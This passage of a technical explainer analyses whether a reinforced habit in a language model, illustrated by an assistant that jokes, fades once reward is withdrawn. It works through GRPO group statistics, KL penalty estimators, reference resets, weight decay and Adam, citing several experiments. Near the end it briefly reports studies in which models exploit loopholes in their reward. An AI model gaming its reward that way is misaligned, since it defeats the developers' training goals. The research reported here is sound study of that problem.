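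The networks had few enough labels that Razin and colleagues could calculate the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training on the correct labels quickly succeeded. Unlucky sampling therefore can't be the only reason a saturated behaviour changes slowly. The experiment also shows that penalising nearly every output doesn't quickly solve the problem, because the scores still barely differ. It doesn't fully test extinction, though, because the networks had learned their old answers from labels rather than reward.

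In a simplified linear setting, Razin and colleagues proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward. In the joke example, one over the variance is roughly one over the probability of a summary, which matches the tenfold increases in the extinction times.

Their other experiments used older language models (GPT-2 and T5-base) on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread. On one of these, a question-answering task, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.10, but it reached 0.54 when supervised training came first. A higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not help. But after supervised training with only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning achieved 96% of the reward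 it achieved after the full supervised phase. For the joking assistant, the equivalent would be to train it briefly on a few answers that end with summaries before relying on reward.

### How often zero-signal groups occur in practice

Zero-signal groups can be common even when nobody has withdrawn a reward. Yu, Li and colleagues' *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, that produced zero-signal groups in 58.77% of its 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

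| Training run | Group size | Share with zero signal |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: MATH | 8 | 58.8% of steps |
| He and colleagues: six Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), 500 MATH problems | 8 | 28% to 45% of groups |
| Nie and colleagues: Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K (school maths) | 4 | 69.3% of 800 groups |

In a run by Nie and colleagues with a single random seed, 54.75% of the groups contained only failures and 14.5% only successes. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 35% in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the problems are for the model, so they don't predict the share for a habit like joking.

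A closer match is Liu, Dong and colleagues' *DLER* (2025), which trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B to give shorter answers. The model habitually wrote long ones, and the new scorer gave zero to any answer over a fixed length. At the start, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because all were too long. The full training method still cut the length of answers by more than 70%. Groups whose answers all scored the same couldn't contribute to this, so the decline must have started with prompts on which some answers were already short enough, then spread to other prompts through the shared weights.

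A run can also stall if rewarded outputs become too rare. Aphale and Liu gave a 3-billion-parameter coding model different amounts of supervised training, followed by the same GRPO training with groups of eight. More supervised training raised the initial success rate from 15% to 19% but made the model's outputs less varied. After GRPO, the version with the least supervised training solved 81% of test problems within ten attempts at its best, compared with 48% for the version with the most.

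In one run of the most-trained version, the success rate per attempt fell to 2%. At that rate, 85% of groups would contain only failures. Such groups don't push the policy in any direction, which helps to explain why the model didn't recover but not why it got worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay did further damage. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

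### Design choices that change the speed

#### Filtering and batch-wise normalisation

Many training recipes discard zero-signal groups, and some then use *dynamic sampling*, which means sampling more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Discarding the zero-signal groups loses nothing because their gradient is zero, and replacing them with mixed groups makes each update larger. But the model still has to produce the rare alternative. At a joke rate of 0.99, it would generate about 13 groups of eight for each one that the algorithm keeps, and at 0.999 about 125. Dynamic sampling therefore reduces the number of updates needed for extinction, but hardly reduces the number of samples. Ordinary maths training requires less extra sampling, and He and colleagues measured 1.8 times the usual amount for a 7-billion-parameter model.

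When reward is withdrawn completely, the prompts that used to produce jokes no longer yield groups with mixed rewards. Dynamic sampling then replaces them all with prompts on which rewards still differ, which has the same effect as dropping them. If the software calculates the KL penalty only on the groups it keeps, filtering also removes the penalty from the joke prompts.

Liu and colleagues combine dynamic sampling with a normalisation that subtracts each group's own average reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If jokes are saturated on every prompt in the batch, this speeds up extinction considerably. At a joke rate of 0.99, the batch's standard deviation is only about 0.09, so a lone summary in a group of eight has an advantage of about 9.4 instead of 2.65. The average step then shrinks with the square root of the summary's probability, so a summary that is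 ten times rarer makes extinction only about three times slower. Most of this benefit disappears if the batch also contains prompts with widely varying rewards, because those prompts determine the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues similarly point out that Adam, a common optimiser, doesn't help prompts with little reward spread, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and their share of it stays negligible.

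#### Fixed-reference advantages

Nie and colleagues replace the group's average with a fixed reference. Their *Sign* advantage is $2r - 1$, which gives +1 to a rewarded answer and −1 to an unrewarded one, regardless of the other answers in the group. This is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 25.5% of the test problems in GSM8K. After 200 training steps with groups of four, it solved 73.8% with Sign advantages and 28.4% with normalised group averages. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. On a harder set of problems, the models trained with groups of eight scored 29.3% with Sign and 32.3% with normalised group averages, so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

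For the joking assistant, Sign makes selective withdrawal work twice as fast on average as plain REINFORCE. Near saturation, this is faster than normalised GRPO with groups of four but slower than normalised GRPO with groups of eight, which is about 2.65 times as fast as REINFORCE. At a joke rate of 0.99, nearly half of the average decline under Sign comes from all-joke groups, each of which lowers the logit slightly, so the joke rate starts to fall even before the first summary is sampled.

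#### Down-weighting negative advantages

When few answers succeed, most advantages are negative. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, multiply the negative ones by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. One might expect this to protect the jokes, since it weakens the updates that push them down. In the one-logit example, it multiplies the speed of extinction by

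$$p + w\,(1-p)$$

At a joke rate of 0.99, even ignoring negative advantages entirely ($w = 0$) slows the decline by only 1%, because nearly all of the decline comes from the rewarded summaries. At a joke rate of 0.1, it makes the decline ten times slower. Extinction would therefore start with hardly any delay, but occasional jokes would persist for a long time.

Sana and colleagues tested the weights on a different problem, diagnosing faults in mobile networks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The final reward was 0.71 with $w = 0$, 0.72 with $w = 1$ and 0.83 with $w = 0.6$. Without negative updates, the answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens. An adaptive version that raises the weight as successes become more common reached 0.84. This version would also suit extinction, because the weight would be highest when jokes had become rare and the negative updates mattered most.

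### All-fail groups when nothing can succeed

Nie and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to promise extinction even when every answer fails. Let $u$ be the probability that an answer earns reward. If every failed answer has an advantage of $-c$, the groups that contain only failures contribute an average change in the weights proportional to

$$c\,(1-u)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta u$$

This points in the direction that makes success more likely, because pushing down sampled failures moves probability towards outputs the model hasn't sampled, including the successful ones. Under selective withdrawal, the successful outputs are the summaries, so the groups with only jokes help reduce joking.

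The theorem assumes that $u$ is strictly between 0 and 1. Under total withdrawal no output can succeed, so $u$ is 0 for all weights, and its gradient and the average contribution are also 0. Sign gives −1 to every answer, so the contributions cancel in the same way as with the outdated baseline of 1 in the previous section.

The result for Nie and colleagues' weakest model, Qwen3.5-2B, is consistent with this limit. The model solved 17.4% of the test problems both before and after 200 steps with Sign, which they attribute to a success rate close to zero on most problems. This doesn't prove the limit, because 200 steps are too few to distinguish a very small gradient from none.

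When reward is withdrawn completely, normalised GRPO leaves the weights unchanged, while Sign keeps making updates that cancel only on average, so the joke rate drifts. Two other methods for getting a training signal from groups with identical rewards also fail to favour answers without a joke, because when every answer scores zero, they give all of them the same negative advantage. He et al. add invented rewards to such a group before calculating its mean and standard deviation. If every answer in a batch of eight-answer groups scored zero, their formula would give each one an advantage of about −0.81. Zhang et al. replace the mean with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1, so eight failures out of eight produce a baseline of 0.1.

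## Forces that act when there is no reward

When every answer scores zero, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but the weights can still move. Most training runs add terms to the update that don't depend on reward, and the optimiser carries over some of its past gradients. In the zero-signal steps that Yu and colleagues counted, only the KL penalty was left to guide training. If a joking assistant no longer receives any reward, whether the habit fades depends on these forces.

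### Where the KL penalty leads

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that achieves the maximum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

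The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times an exponential function of its reward. If every answer earns zero reward, this factor is 1 for all of them and the best policy is the reference model. The joke rate therefore returns to the rate at which the reference model jokes (the *reference rate*), not to zero.

For the choice between a joke and another ending, the formula becomes $z^* = z_{\text{ref}} + (r_{\text{joke}} - r_{\text{other}})/\beta$. The table gives the resulting joke rates for an assistant that originally joked in 1% of its answers.

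| $\beta$ | Only jokes earn 1 | Nothing earns reward | Only other endings earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1% | 0.00005% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1% | 0.4% |

A strong penalty prevents the habit from forming. Once it has formed, only selective withdrawal reduces it below the reference rate. If correct answers still earn a point with or without a joke, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the same for both, so the share of correct answers that contain a joke also returns to its level in the reference model.

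None of this applies to prompts dropped from training. The algorithm computes the penalty only on the prompts it trains on, so the penalty does not directly constrain answers to the others.

### How fast the penalty works

Differentiating the penalty for the one-logit policy gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the equation for selective withdrawal with $\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward difference. The penalty acts like a reward for not joking that grows as the assistant moves further from the reference. At a joke rate of 0.99 and a reference rate of 0.01, the two logits are 9.2 apart, but $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099, so the pull is about 0.09$\beta$. At a joke rate of 0.5, the logits are half as far apart, but $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so the pull is about 1.15$\beta$, nearly thirteen times as strong.

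The decline therefore starts slowly and speeds up, as it does under selective withdrawal. The next table gives the average time to fall to one half, again in units of $1/\alpha$ updates.

| Starting joke rate | KL penalty alone, $\beta = 0.1$ | Selective withdrawal, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 136 | 108 |
| 0.999 | 980 | 1,013 |

At this strength, the penalty alone reduces joking about as fast as a full point of reward for the alternative. Starting from a joke rate of 99%, more than four-fifths of the time is spent getting down to 90%. The pull weakens again near the reference rate. Falling from 50% to 10% takes 42 units, but falling from 10% to 2% takes roughly another 360, so an assistant can keep joking noticeably more than its reference model long after the habit seems to have gone.

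The times are inversely proportional to $\beta$, and developers choose very different values. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes unusually long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, uses 0.0001. At that value, the joke rate would take about 136,000 units to fall from 0.99 to one half, over a thousand times as long as under selective withdrawal. In theory, a penalty that small would still return the model to the reference model, but a run would normally end long before the joke rate changed noticeably.

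### When the penalty protects the habit

If the developer resets the reference to the current policy after the assistant has learned to joke, $z - z_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the penalty exerts no pull. When all reward is then withdrawn, the joke rate stays where it was at the reset, and the penalty corrects any random drift.

Resetting the reference model can even stop selective withdrawal from extinguishing a behaviour. Suppose the new reference model jokes 99% of the time and only summaries now earn a point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimum still gives a joke rate of 0.4%, but the rate is 78% with $\beta = 0.3$ and 97% with $\beta = 1$, however long training continues.

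*Scaling Up RL* gives a reason to reset the reference policy. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. The NVIDIA team therefore replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimiser whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the first reset, scores that had begun to fall started to rise again. In the third of the project's eight runs, the model began repeating answers without ever ending them. The team added a penalty for answers that didn't terminate properly, which modestly reduced answer length.

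*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested resetting the reference at regular intervals on a task of summarising Reddit posts. A separate reward model preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets to human-written ones 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the same model trained with a fixed reference. Resets gave better results in three of four models and nearly equal results in the fourth.

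They also report that if each stage of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, the optimal policy after $i$ stages is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. This is because each stage multiplies the previous stage's result by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the exponents add.

The equivalence depends on the reward staying the same. Suppose jokes earn a point through three stages with $\beta = 0.3$, and the reference is reset after each stage. The joke rate reaches 99.6%, the same rate as with the original reference and $\beta = 0.1$. If the developer then withdraws all reward, the optimum drops back to 1% with the original reference but stays at 99.6% with resets, because the three earlier factors are now part of the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues didn't withdraw any reward, so this last step is an inference from their formula.

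Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replace occasional resets with a continuous one. Their anchor is a moving average of the policy's weights, updated at every step as $\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$. If we set the reward gradient in their equations to zero, the policy and the anchor move towards each other until they meet. For a small gap, the policy covers only the fraction

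$$\frac{\alpha\beta F}{1 - \eta + \alpha\beta F}$$

of the distance, where $F$ measures how strongly the weights affect the policy and equals $p(1-p)$ in the one-logit case. At a joke rate of 0.99 with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, this is 1% for $\eta = 0.99$ and about half for $\eta = 0.9999$. A fast-moving anchor comes to the joking policy long before the policy can return to it.

The reference can also have the habit from the start. Developers often begin reinforcement learning with a model trained to imitate another model's outputs, as in *Scaling Up RL*. If those outputs contained many jokes, the frozen copy will joke too, and the penalty will push the model to keep a habit that this run never rewarded. *KDRL* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a KL term that pulls the model towards a stronger teacher, so the same should happen there if the teacher has the habit.

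### Schedules, and recipes without a penalty

Some recipes change $\beta$ during training, so the effect of withdrawing a reward also depends on when it is withdrawn. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, sets $\beta$ to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with no penalty, and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of 0.10. More varied outputs should help extinction under selective withdrawal. But if all reward disappeared after step 80, there would be no penalty to pull the policy back.

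*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses an adaptive rule instead. It multiplies $\beta$ by 1.5 when the measured divergence is more than 20% above a target of 0.03, divides it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below, and keeps it between 0.02 and 0.15. The penalty can go from one limit to the other in five updates. If the jokes account for most of the divergence, this rule would raise the penalty while they are common and lower it as they become rarer, which would further slow their already slow return to the reference rate.

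Other recipes have no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as recent examples, and the Kimi team's report as one that kept the penalty for stability. *Scaling Up RL* cites several papers that argue for removing it, but suggests that their argument mostly applies to base models with no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's model, which already reasoned coherently, still benefited from a small penalty.

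Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients of the expected reward. Their method outperformed the KL penalty in their experiments, but it can't fill the same role in extinction. If no answer receives any reward, the gradient of the expected reward is zero, so there is nothing to penalise.

### The same penalty, implemented differently

A KL term in the training code doesn't guarantee a pull towards the reference model. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so the software estimates it from the answers that the model sampled. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the three common estimators are

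$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

The software can subtract the divergence estimate from the reward, as PPO for language models traditionally does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Tang and Munos point out that an accurate estimate can still have the wrong gradient. The gradient of the true divergence accounts for both how the estimate changes on a given answer and how the choice of answers changes, but differentiating the estimate on answers already sampled captures only the first.

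The next table applies the formulas to the joking assistant, with a reference rate of 0.01 and no reward. It gives the average push on the logit, where a negative number means fewer jokes.

| Estimator and place | Joke rate 0.99 | Joke rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.09$\beta$ | −1.15$\beta$ |
| $k_2$ in the loss | −0.09$\beta$ | −1.15$\beta$ |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.98$\beta$ | −0.49$\beta$ |
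| $k_3$ in the reward | +0.89$\beta$ | −0.66$\beta$ |

The first two forms of the KL penalty have the correct gradient. The third has no effect on average because its gradient is that of the answer's log-probability, which averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy, as a baseline's contribution does. An assistant trained with the third form would keep making jokes after reward was withdrawn entirely, even though the developer had set a KL penalty and could see its value in the logs.

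GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, so the policy follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. The equation becomes $dz/dt = -\beta(p - p_{\text{ref}})$. Without reward, the policy still ends at the reference model, but there is no slow start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average path from 0.99 to one half takes 57 units of time instead of 136, and from 0.999 it takes 80 instead of 980.

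That average comes from very uneven updates. At a joke rate of 0.99, a sampled joke has almost no effect, and nearly all of the pull comes from the one answer in a hundred without a joke, which gets a weight of $0.99/0.01 = 99$. At 0.999 the weight is 990, and with a step size of 0.1, a single such answer would move the logit by almost 10. Most software limits the size of a gradient, which would shrink these rare jumps and remove much of the average pull. So GRPO's penalty also depends on the policy sampling answers without a joke, even though no reward is involved.

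The $k_3$ estimates in the last row average out to the true divergence, but $k_3$ is 93.4 for an answer without a joke and only 3.6 for one with a joke, because a large $w$ makes the estimate large. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward therefore penalises the rare, reference-like answer far more heavily than the joke, which makes the already saturated habit of joking more saturated.

#### Experiments with these estimators

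Tang and Munos ran two experiments that resemble total withdrawal, since the KL term was the only force. In the first, a policy over 100 options started at a random distance from its reference and took four samples per update. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, as did $k_3$ in the loss, but more slowly. With $k_1$ in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because zero-average noise made the policy drift randomly. In the second, they used the KL term to pull an 8-billion-parameter model towards a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient worked, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress.

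This seems to contradict the table, where $k_3$ in the loss is the fastest at 0.99. The discrepancy may arise partly because a few samples per update mostly miss the rare outputs that its gradient depends on. Its gradient is also weaker than the correct one when the policy is less saturated, as in the right-hand column. Neither experiment started from a behaviour that reward had created, so they test the estimators rather than extinction.

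In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four of these combinations with reward still in place. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a penalty. With $k_3$ in the reward, every run partly or completely collapsed. Runs with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss were stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. These results fit the formulas well, although a collapse with reward still in place has more than one possible cause.

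The choice between the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss may matter less when the policy has stayed close to its reference. Tang and Munos found that the two gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with $\beta = 0.001$. A policy with a saturated habit is far from the reference, at least at the point in the answer where the joke begins.

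#### Removing the dependence on rare samples

At each position in an answer, the model has already computed a probability for every possible next token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses these probabilities to replace the estimate for the sampled token with an exact calculation over all possible tokens. Zhang and Ba do the same for the most probable tokens and sample only from the rest, which saves memory. In the joke example, the exact calculation gives a pull of 0.09$\beta$ at the deciding token whether or not the sampled answer contains a joke, so the policy can change before it samples an alternative.

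Zhang and Ba explain that a penalty on the whole answer penalises each token for the divergence of everything that follows it, which a token-level penalty doesn't do. If the assistant has learned to set up its jokes several sentences ahead, only the whole-answer penalty discourages a set-up because of the punchline it leads to. Zhang and Ba still recommend the token-level penalty for long reasoning tasks, where they found that the whole-answer penalty didn't help.

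*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the gradients of all these sample-based estimators are biased when the software trains on answers from a slightly older version of the policy. This includes the gradient of $k_2$, though its bias is usually smaller.

#### Group normalisation can cancel $\beta$

Suppose a developer uses GRPO but subtracts $\beta k_1$ from the reward. After total withdrawal, the answers' scores differ only by this penalty. The differences between scores and the scores' standard deviation are both proportional to $\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels when GRPO normalises the group. Seven jokes and one other answer get the same advantages as if the other answer had earned a full point. Even $\beta = 0.0001$ would then act like a strong reward for not joking, until the joke rate approached its reference rate.

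This is an inference from the formula for two possible endings. In a real answer, hundreds of other tokens also contribute to the divergence, and their variation would account for much of the standard deviation. The standard form of GRPO avoids the effect because, as Lambert describes, it applies the penalty in the loss, after the normalisation.

### Entropy bonuses

The remaining forces follow from the update rules, and the figures below are derivations rather than measurements. An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. With strength $\tau$, it changes the one-logit policy by

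$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\tau\,p(1-p)\,z$$

This is the KL equation with $z_{\text{ref}} = 0$, so the bonus acts like a KL penalty whose reference model chooses at random. At a joke rate of 0.99, it pushes the rate down about half as strongly as a KL penalty with the same coefficient and a reference rate of 0.01. But it would push a joke rate of 0.1 up, because it raises the probability of the rarer option.

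With an entropy bonus alone, the joke rate in the small model would settle at one half. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and choosing them all equally often would produce nonsense, so developers have to keep the bonus weak or balance it with another force. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and an entropy bonus of 0.01, the joke rate settles at 1.5%, slightly above the reference rate of 1%. Under selective withdrawal, the bonus is more useful for keeping alternatives from becoming too rare to sample.

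### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In AdamW, a common optimiser, the fraction is the learning rate multiplied by a decay setting, and the shrinking continues even if the gradient is zero. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* uses a learning rate that starts at 0.000001 and a decay setting of 0.01, so a weight loses at most one part in 100 million per step. Over the 1,000 steps of that training run, decay shrinks a weight by no more than 0.001%.

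When developers train all the weights, weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards their values before the habit formed, so it has no particular tendency to undo the jokes. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains only an added correction, the product of two small matrices. Decay shrinks these matrices and therefore the correction, which moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. If the jokes came from the correction, they should fade with it.

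With the settings above, however, weight decay would take about 35 million steps to halve the correction, and roughly 350,000 even with a learning rate a hundred times higher. If the developer merges the LoRA correction into the main weights before starting a new one, decay pulls the model towards the merged version, which still makes the jokes, so merging has the same effect as resetting the reference.

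### What Adam does with the last gradients

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. The usual settings, which *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* uses, retain 90% of the first average and 99.9% of the second at each step.

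When the reward disappears, the first average falls to zero gradually. If recent updates were making jokes more likely, the weights keep moving in that direction, by steps that shrink about 10% each time. These steps add up to about nine times the last step taken with reward. Withdrawing the reward can therefore strengthen the habit slightly at first. The effect ends within a few dozen steps and is too small to matter in most runs.

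Adam's division by recent gradient size could have a larger effect. If only the KL penalty remains, its gradient may be tiny, but after enough steps Adam divides it by an equally tiny average. The step size then no longer depends on $\beta$, so even a very small penalty moves the weights at the full learning rate.

After reward is withdrawn, the KL penalty moves the weights in small steps until the old reward gradients fade from the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. This average falls by only 0.1% per update. If the reward gradients were a thousand times larger than the KL gradient, the steps would be only 1.6 times their initial size after 1,000 updates and would take about 14,000 updates to reach nearly full size. The old reward gradients would therefore keep the penalty weak for almost all of a run of ordinary length.

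If the developer starts a new training stage with a restarted optimiser, zero reward and the original reference model, the first KL update is full-sized because the optimiser has no averages from earlier gradients. The resets in *Scaling Up RL* wouldn't have this effect, because they replace the reference model at the same time, which makes the KL gradient zero.

Full-sized steps also require the gradient to point the same way at each update. At a joke rate of 0.99, with $k_1$ in the reward and one sample per update, the average gradient is a fifth of its typical size, so Adam's steps would make about a fifth of the possible progress. With 256 samples per update, they would make about 96% of it. Full-sized steps also require that there be no reward gradient at all. If the same weights also serve programming prompts that still earn reward, the larger gradients from those prompts determine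 Adam's divisor, and the KL penalty on the joke prompts stays as weak as its $\beta$ suggests.

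## Experiments in which a learned behaviour stops paying

The predictions so far come from formulas, and a fairly simple experiment could test them. A researcher would take a model that seldom jokes, reward jokes until nearly every answer has one, and then continue training several copies of that checkpoint. One copy would get no reward for any answer, another would get a point only for summaries, and a third would train only on programming problems. The researcher would run each condition with and without a KL penalty towards the original model, count jokes on a fixed set of prompts every few steps, and repeat each run with several random seeds because the joke rate can drift by chance.

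No published study seems to have reinforced a behaviour in a language model, then withdrawn the reward to see whether the behaviour fades. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, a preprint dated 26 October 2026, Yin (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to refuse to act on analyses whose evidence doesn't support their conclusions, raising correct refusals from 25% to 100% on 40 test items. Yin mentions a scorer-removal or washout experiment as a test of whether the behaviour would rebound, but did not run it and lists persistence as untested. Even that experiment would reveal little about reinforced behaviour here, because supervised training alone had already brought refusals to 100% before GRPO began.

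*IR³* (2026) proposes repairing a model that exploits its reward by splitting the reward into legitimate and exploited parts, then retraining the model. The simplest method trains on the legitimate part alone, which amounts to selective withdrawal. Another version also subtracts the exploited part, multiplied by a factor $\eta$, so that exploitation lowers the score. An experiment with this version would test a penalty instead of a withdrawal.

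A developer who rewrites the prompts while withdrawing a reward could also mistake the effect of the new prompts for extinction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every answer when their training prompts described it. When the researchers deleted the description at test time, the exploitation almost stopped, although the weights hadn't changed.

### A familiar tool that stops working

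*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on rare alternatives. It studies an agent in a puzzle world that has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer works and the key never does. A failed key produces the same message in both worlds, so the agent can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or because the world has changed.

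If a share $\nu$ of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures, is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, the probability that the key no longer works rises from 5% to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the agent then has one try left, it should switch to the hammer, which has a 57% chance of winning, compared with about 35% (0.43 × 0.8) for the key.

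The researchers trained small GPT models from scratch on 9 million games, played by a scripted player that switched with exactly the probability $\pi(k)$. The main models had 10.7 million parameters. Because they wrote all the training data, the researchers knew how strong the habit of using the key was and could make switching as rare as they liked. They then trained the models with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. An attempt received a reward of 1 if the agent left the room in time and 0 otherwise. A standard run had 200 steps of 512 attempts each.

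When the original model already switched fairly often, reinforcement learning improved its choices both when it should switch and when it should not. After two failures, training raised the probability of choosing the hammer from 56% to 77%. After one failure, when the key was still the better choice, training lowered that probability from 22% to 10%. Training did not simply make the model favour the familiar tool more, even though that tool had earned most of the rewards.

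The results were very different when switching was rare. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions after two failures in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. Training also reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the alternative, the hammer, by between a quarter and a half.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues attribute this to training, which kept rewarding the key because it usually works. That explanation is incomplete if we treat each decision separately, because after two failures the average update should favour the hammer, however rarely the model tries it. One likely reason is that the decisions share weights, so learning not to use the hammer before any failure, when it is nearly always a mistake, may also discourage its use later. The researchers did not examine the models' internals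 to check this.

#### All or nothing

Each run was tested on nine obstacle rules, and the model usually learned to switch tools for all of them or none. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned something general, like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one", from the rules where switching succeeded.

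One number, computed before training, predicted which runs would take off. This is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins:

$$D = \sum_i m\left[1 - (1-q_i)^G\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the original model's chance of such a win in a single attempt at problem $i$, $G$ is the group size, and $m$ is the number of times each problem appears in the run. With about 35 expected successful groups, a run had an even chance of taking off. With 10, about one run in ten took off, and with 80, about nine in ten did.

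Counting the groups that contain a success explains results that counting attempts doesn't, because a second success in the same group adds little. Runs with 400 groups of 256 made as many attempts as runs with groups of 4 and found the hammer about as often, but only 1 in 10 took off, compared with 9 in 10 of the runs with groups of 4. Showing the same 400 problems eight times made all 10 runs take off. None of the 90 earlier runs had learned the switch, but 15 of 20 took off with four or eight times the training budget, almost exactly as the group count predicted.

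The threshold depended on the algorithm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raised it by about half, as did a very strong KL penalty ($\beta = 1$) towards the original model. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled it. But across 910 runs with thirteen settings, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems.

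#### What this implies for selective withdrawal

The models in this experiment learned to use the key by imitation, the scoring rule stayed the same throughout, and the key still opened most chests, so no reward was withdrawn. The experiment is evidence about the other part of selective withdrawal, which is whether training can find the alternative that now earns reward.

For the joking assistant, a successful group is one with at least one rewarded summary. With groups of eight, a run would need about 450 groups to expect 35 successful ones at a joke rate of 99%, about 4,400 at 99.9% and about 44,000 at 99.99%. A run as large as the standard one in the puzzle world would have 12,800 groups, enough at 99% and 99.9% but not at 99.99%. The number 35 probably won't carry over. In the one-logit example, with normalised GRPO and a step size of 0.1, 35 mixed groups would only lower the joke rate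 from 99.9% to 99.7%. The shared weights in a language model could make the change much faster, as they did when the small models learned nine rules at once.

Answers without jokes should not become rarer if jokes are no longer rewarded on any prompt, because then no reward strengthens joking. They could become rarer if the developer withdraws the reward on some prompts and leaves it on others. Suppose jokes are no longer rewarded in answers about tax but are still rewarded in casual conversation. Training on casual prompts would keep strengthening the general habit of joking, and might make tax answers without jokes too rare to be sampled during training, so the point they now receive could not reinforce them.

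The all-or-nothing pattern also makes a single run poor evidence. Near the threshold, two runs with identical settings can end with opposite results, so a developer who tried only one might conclude that the behaviour was permanent or that it was trivial to remove.

### Behaviours that faded while something else paid

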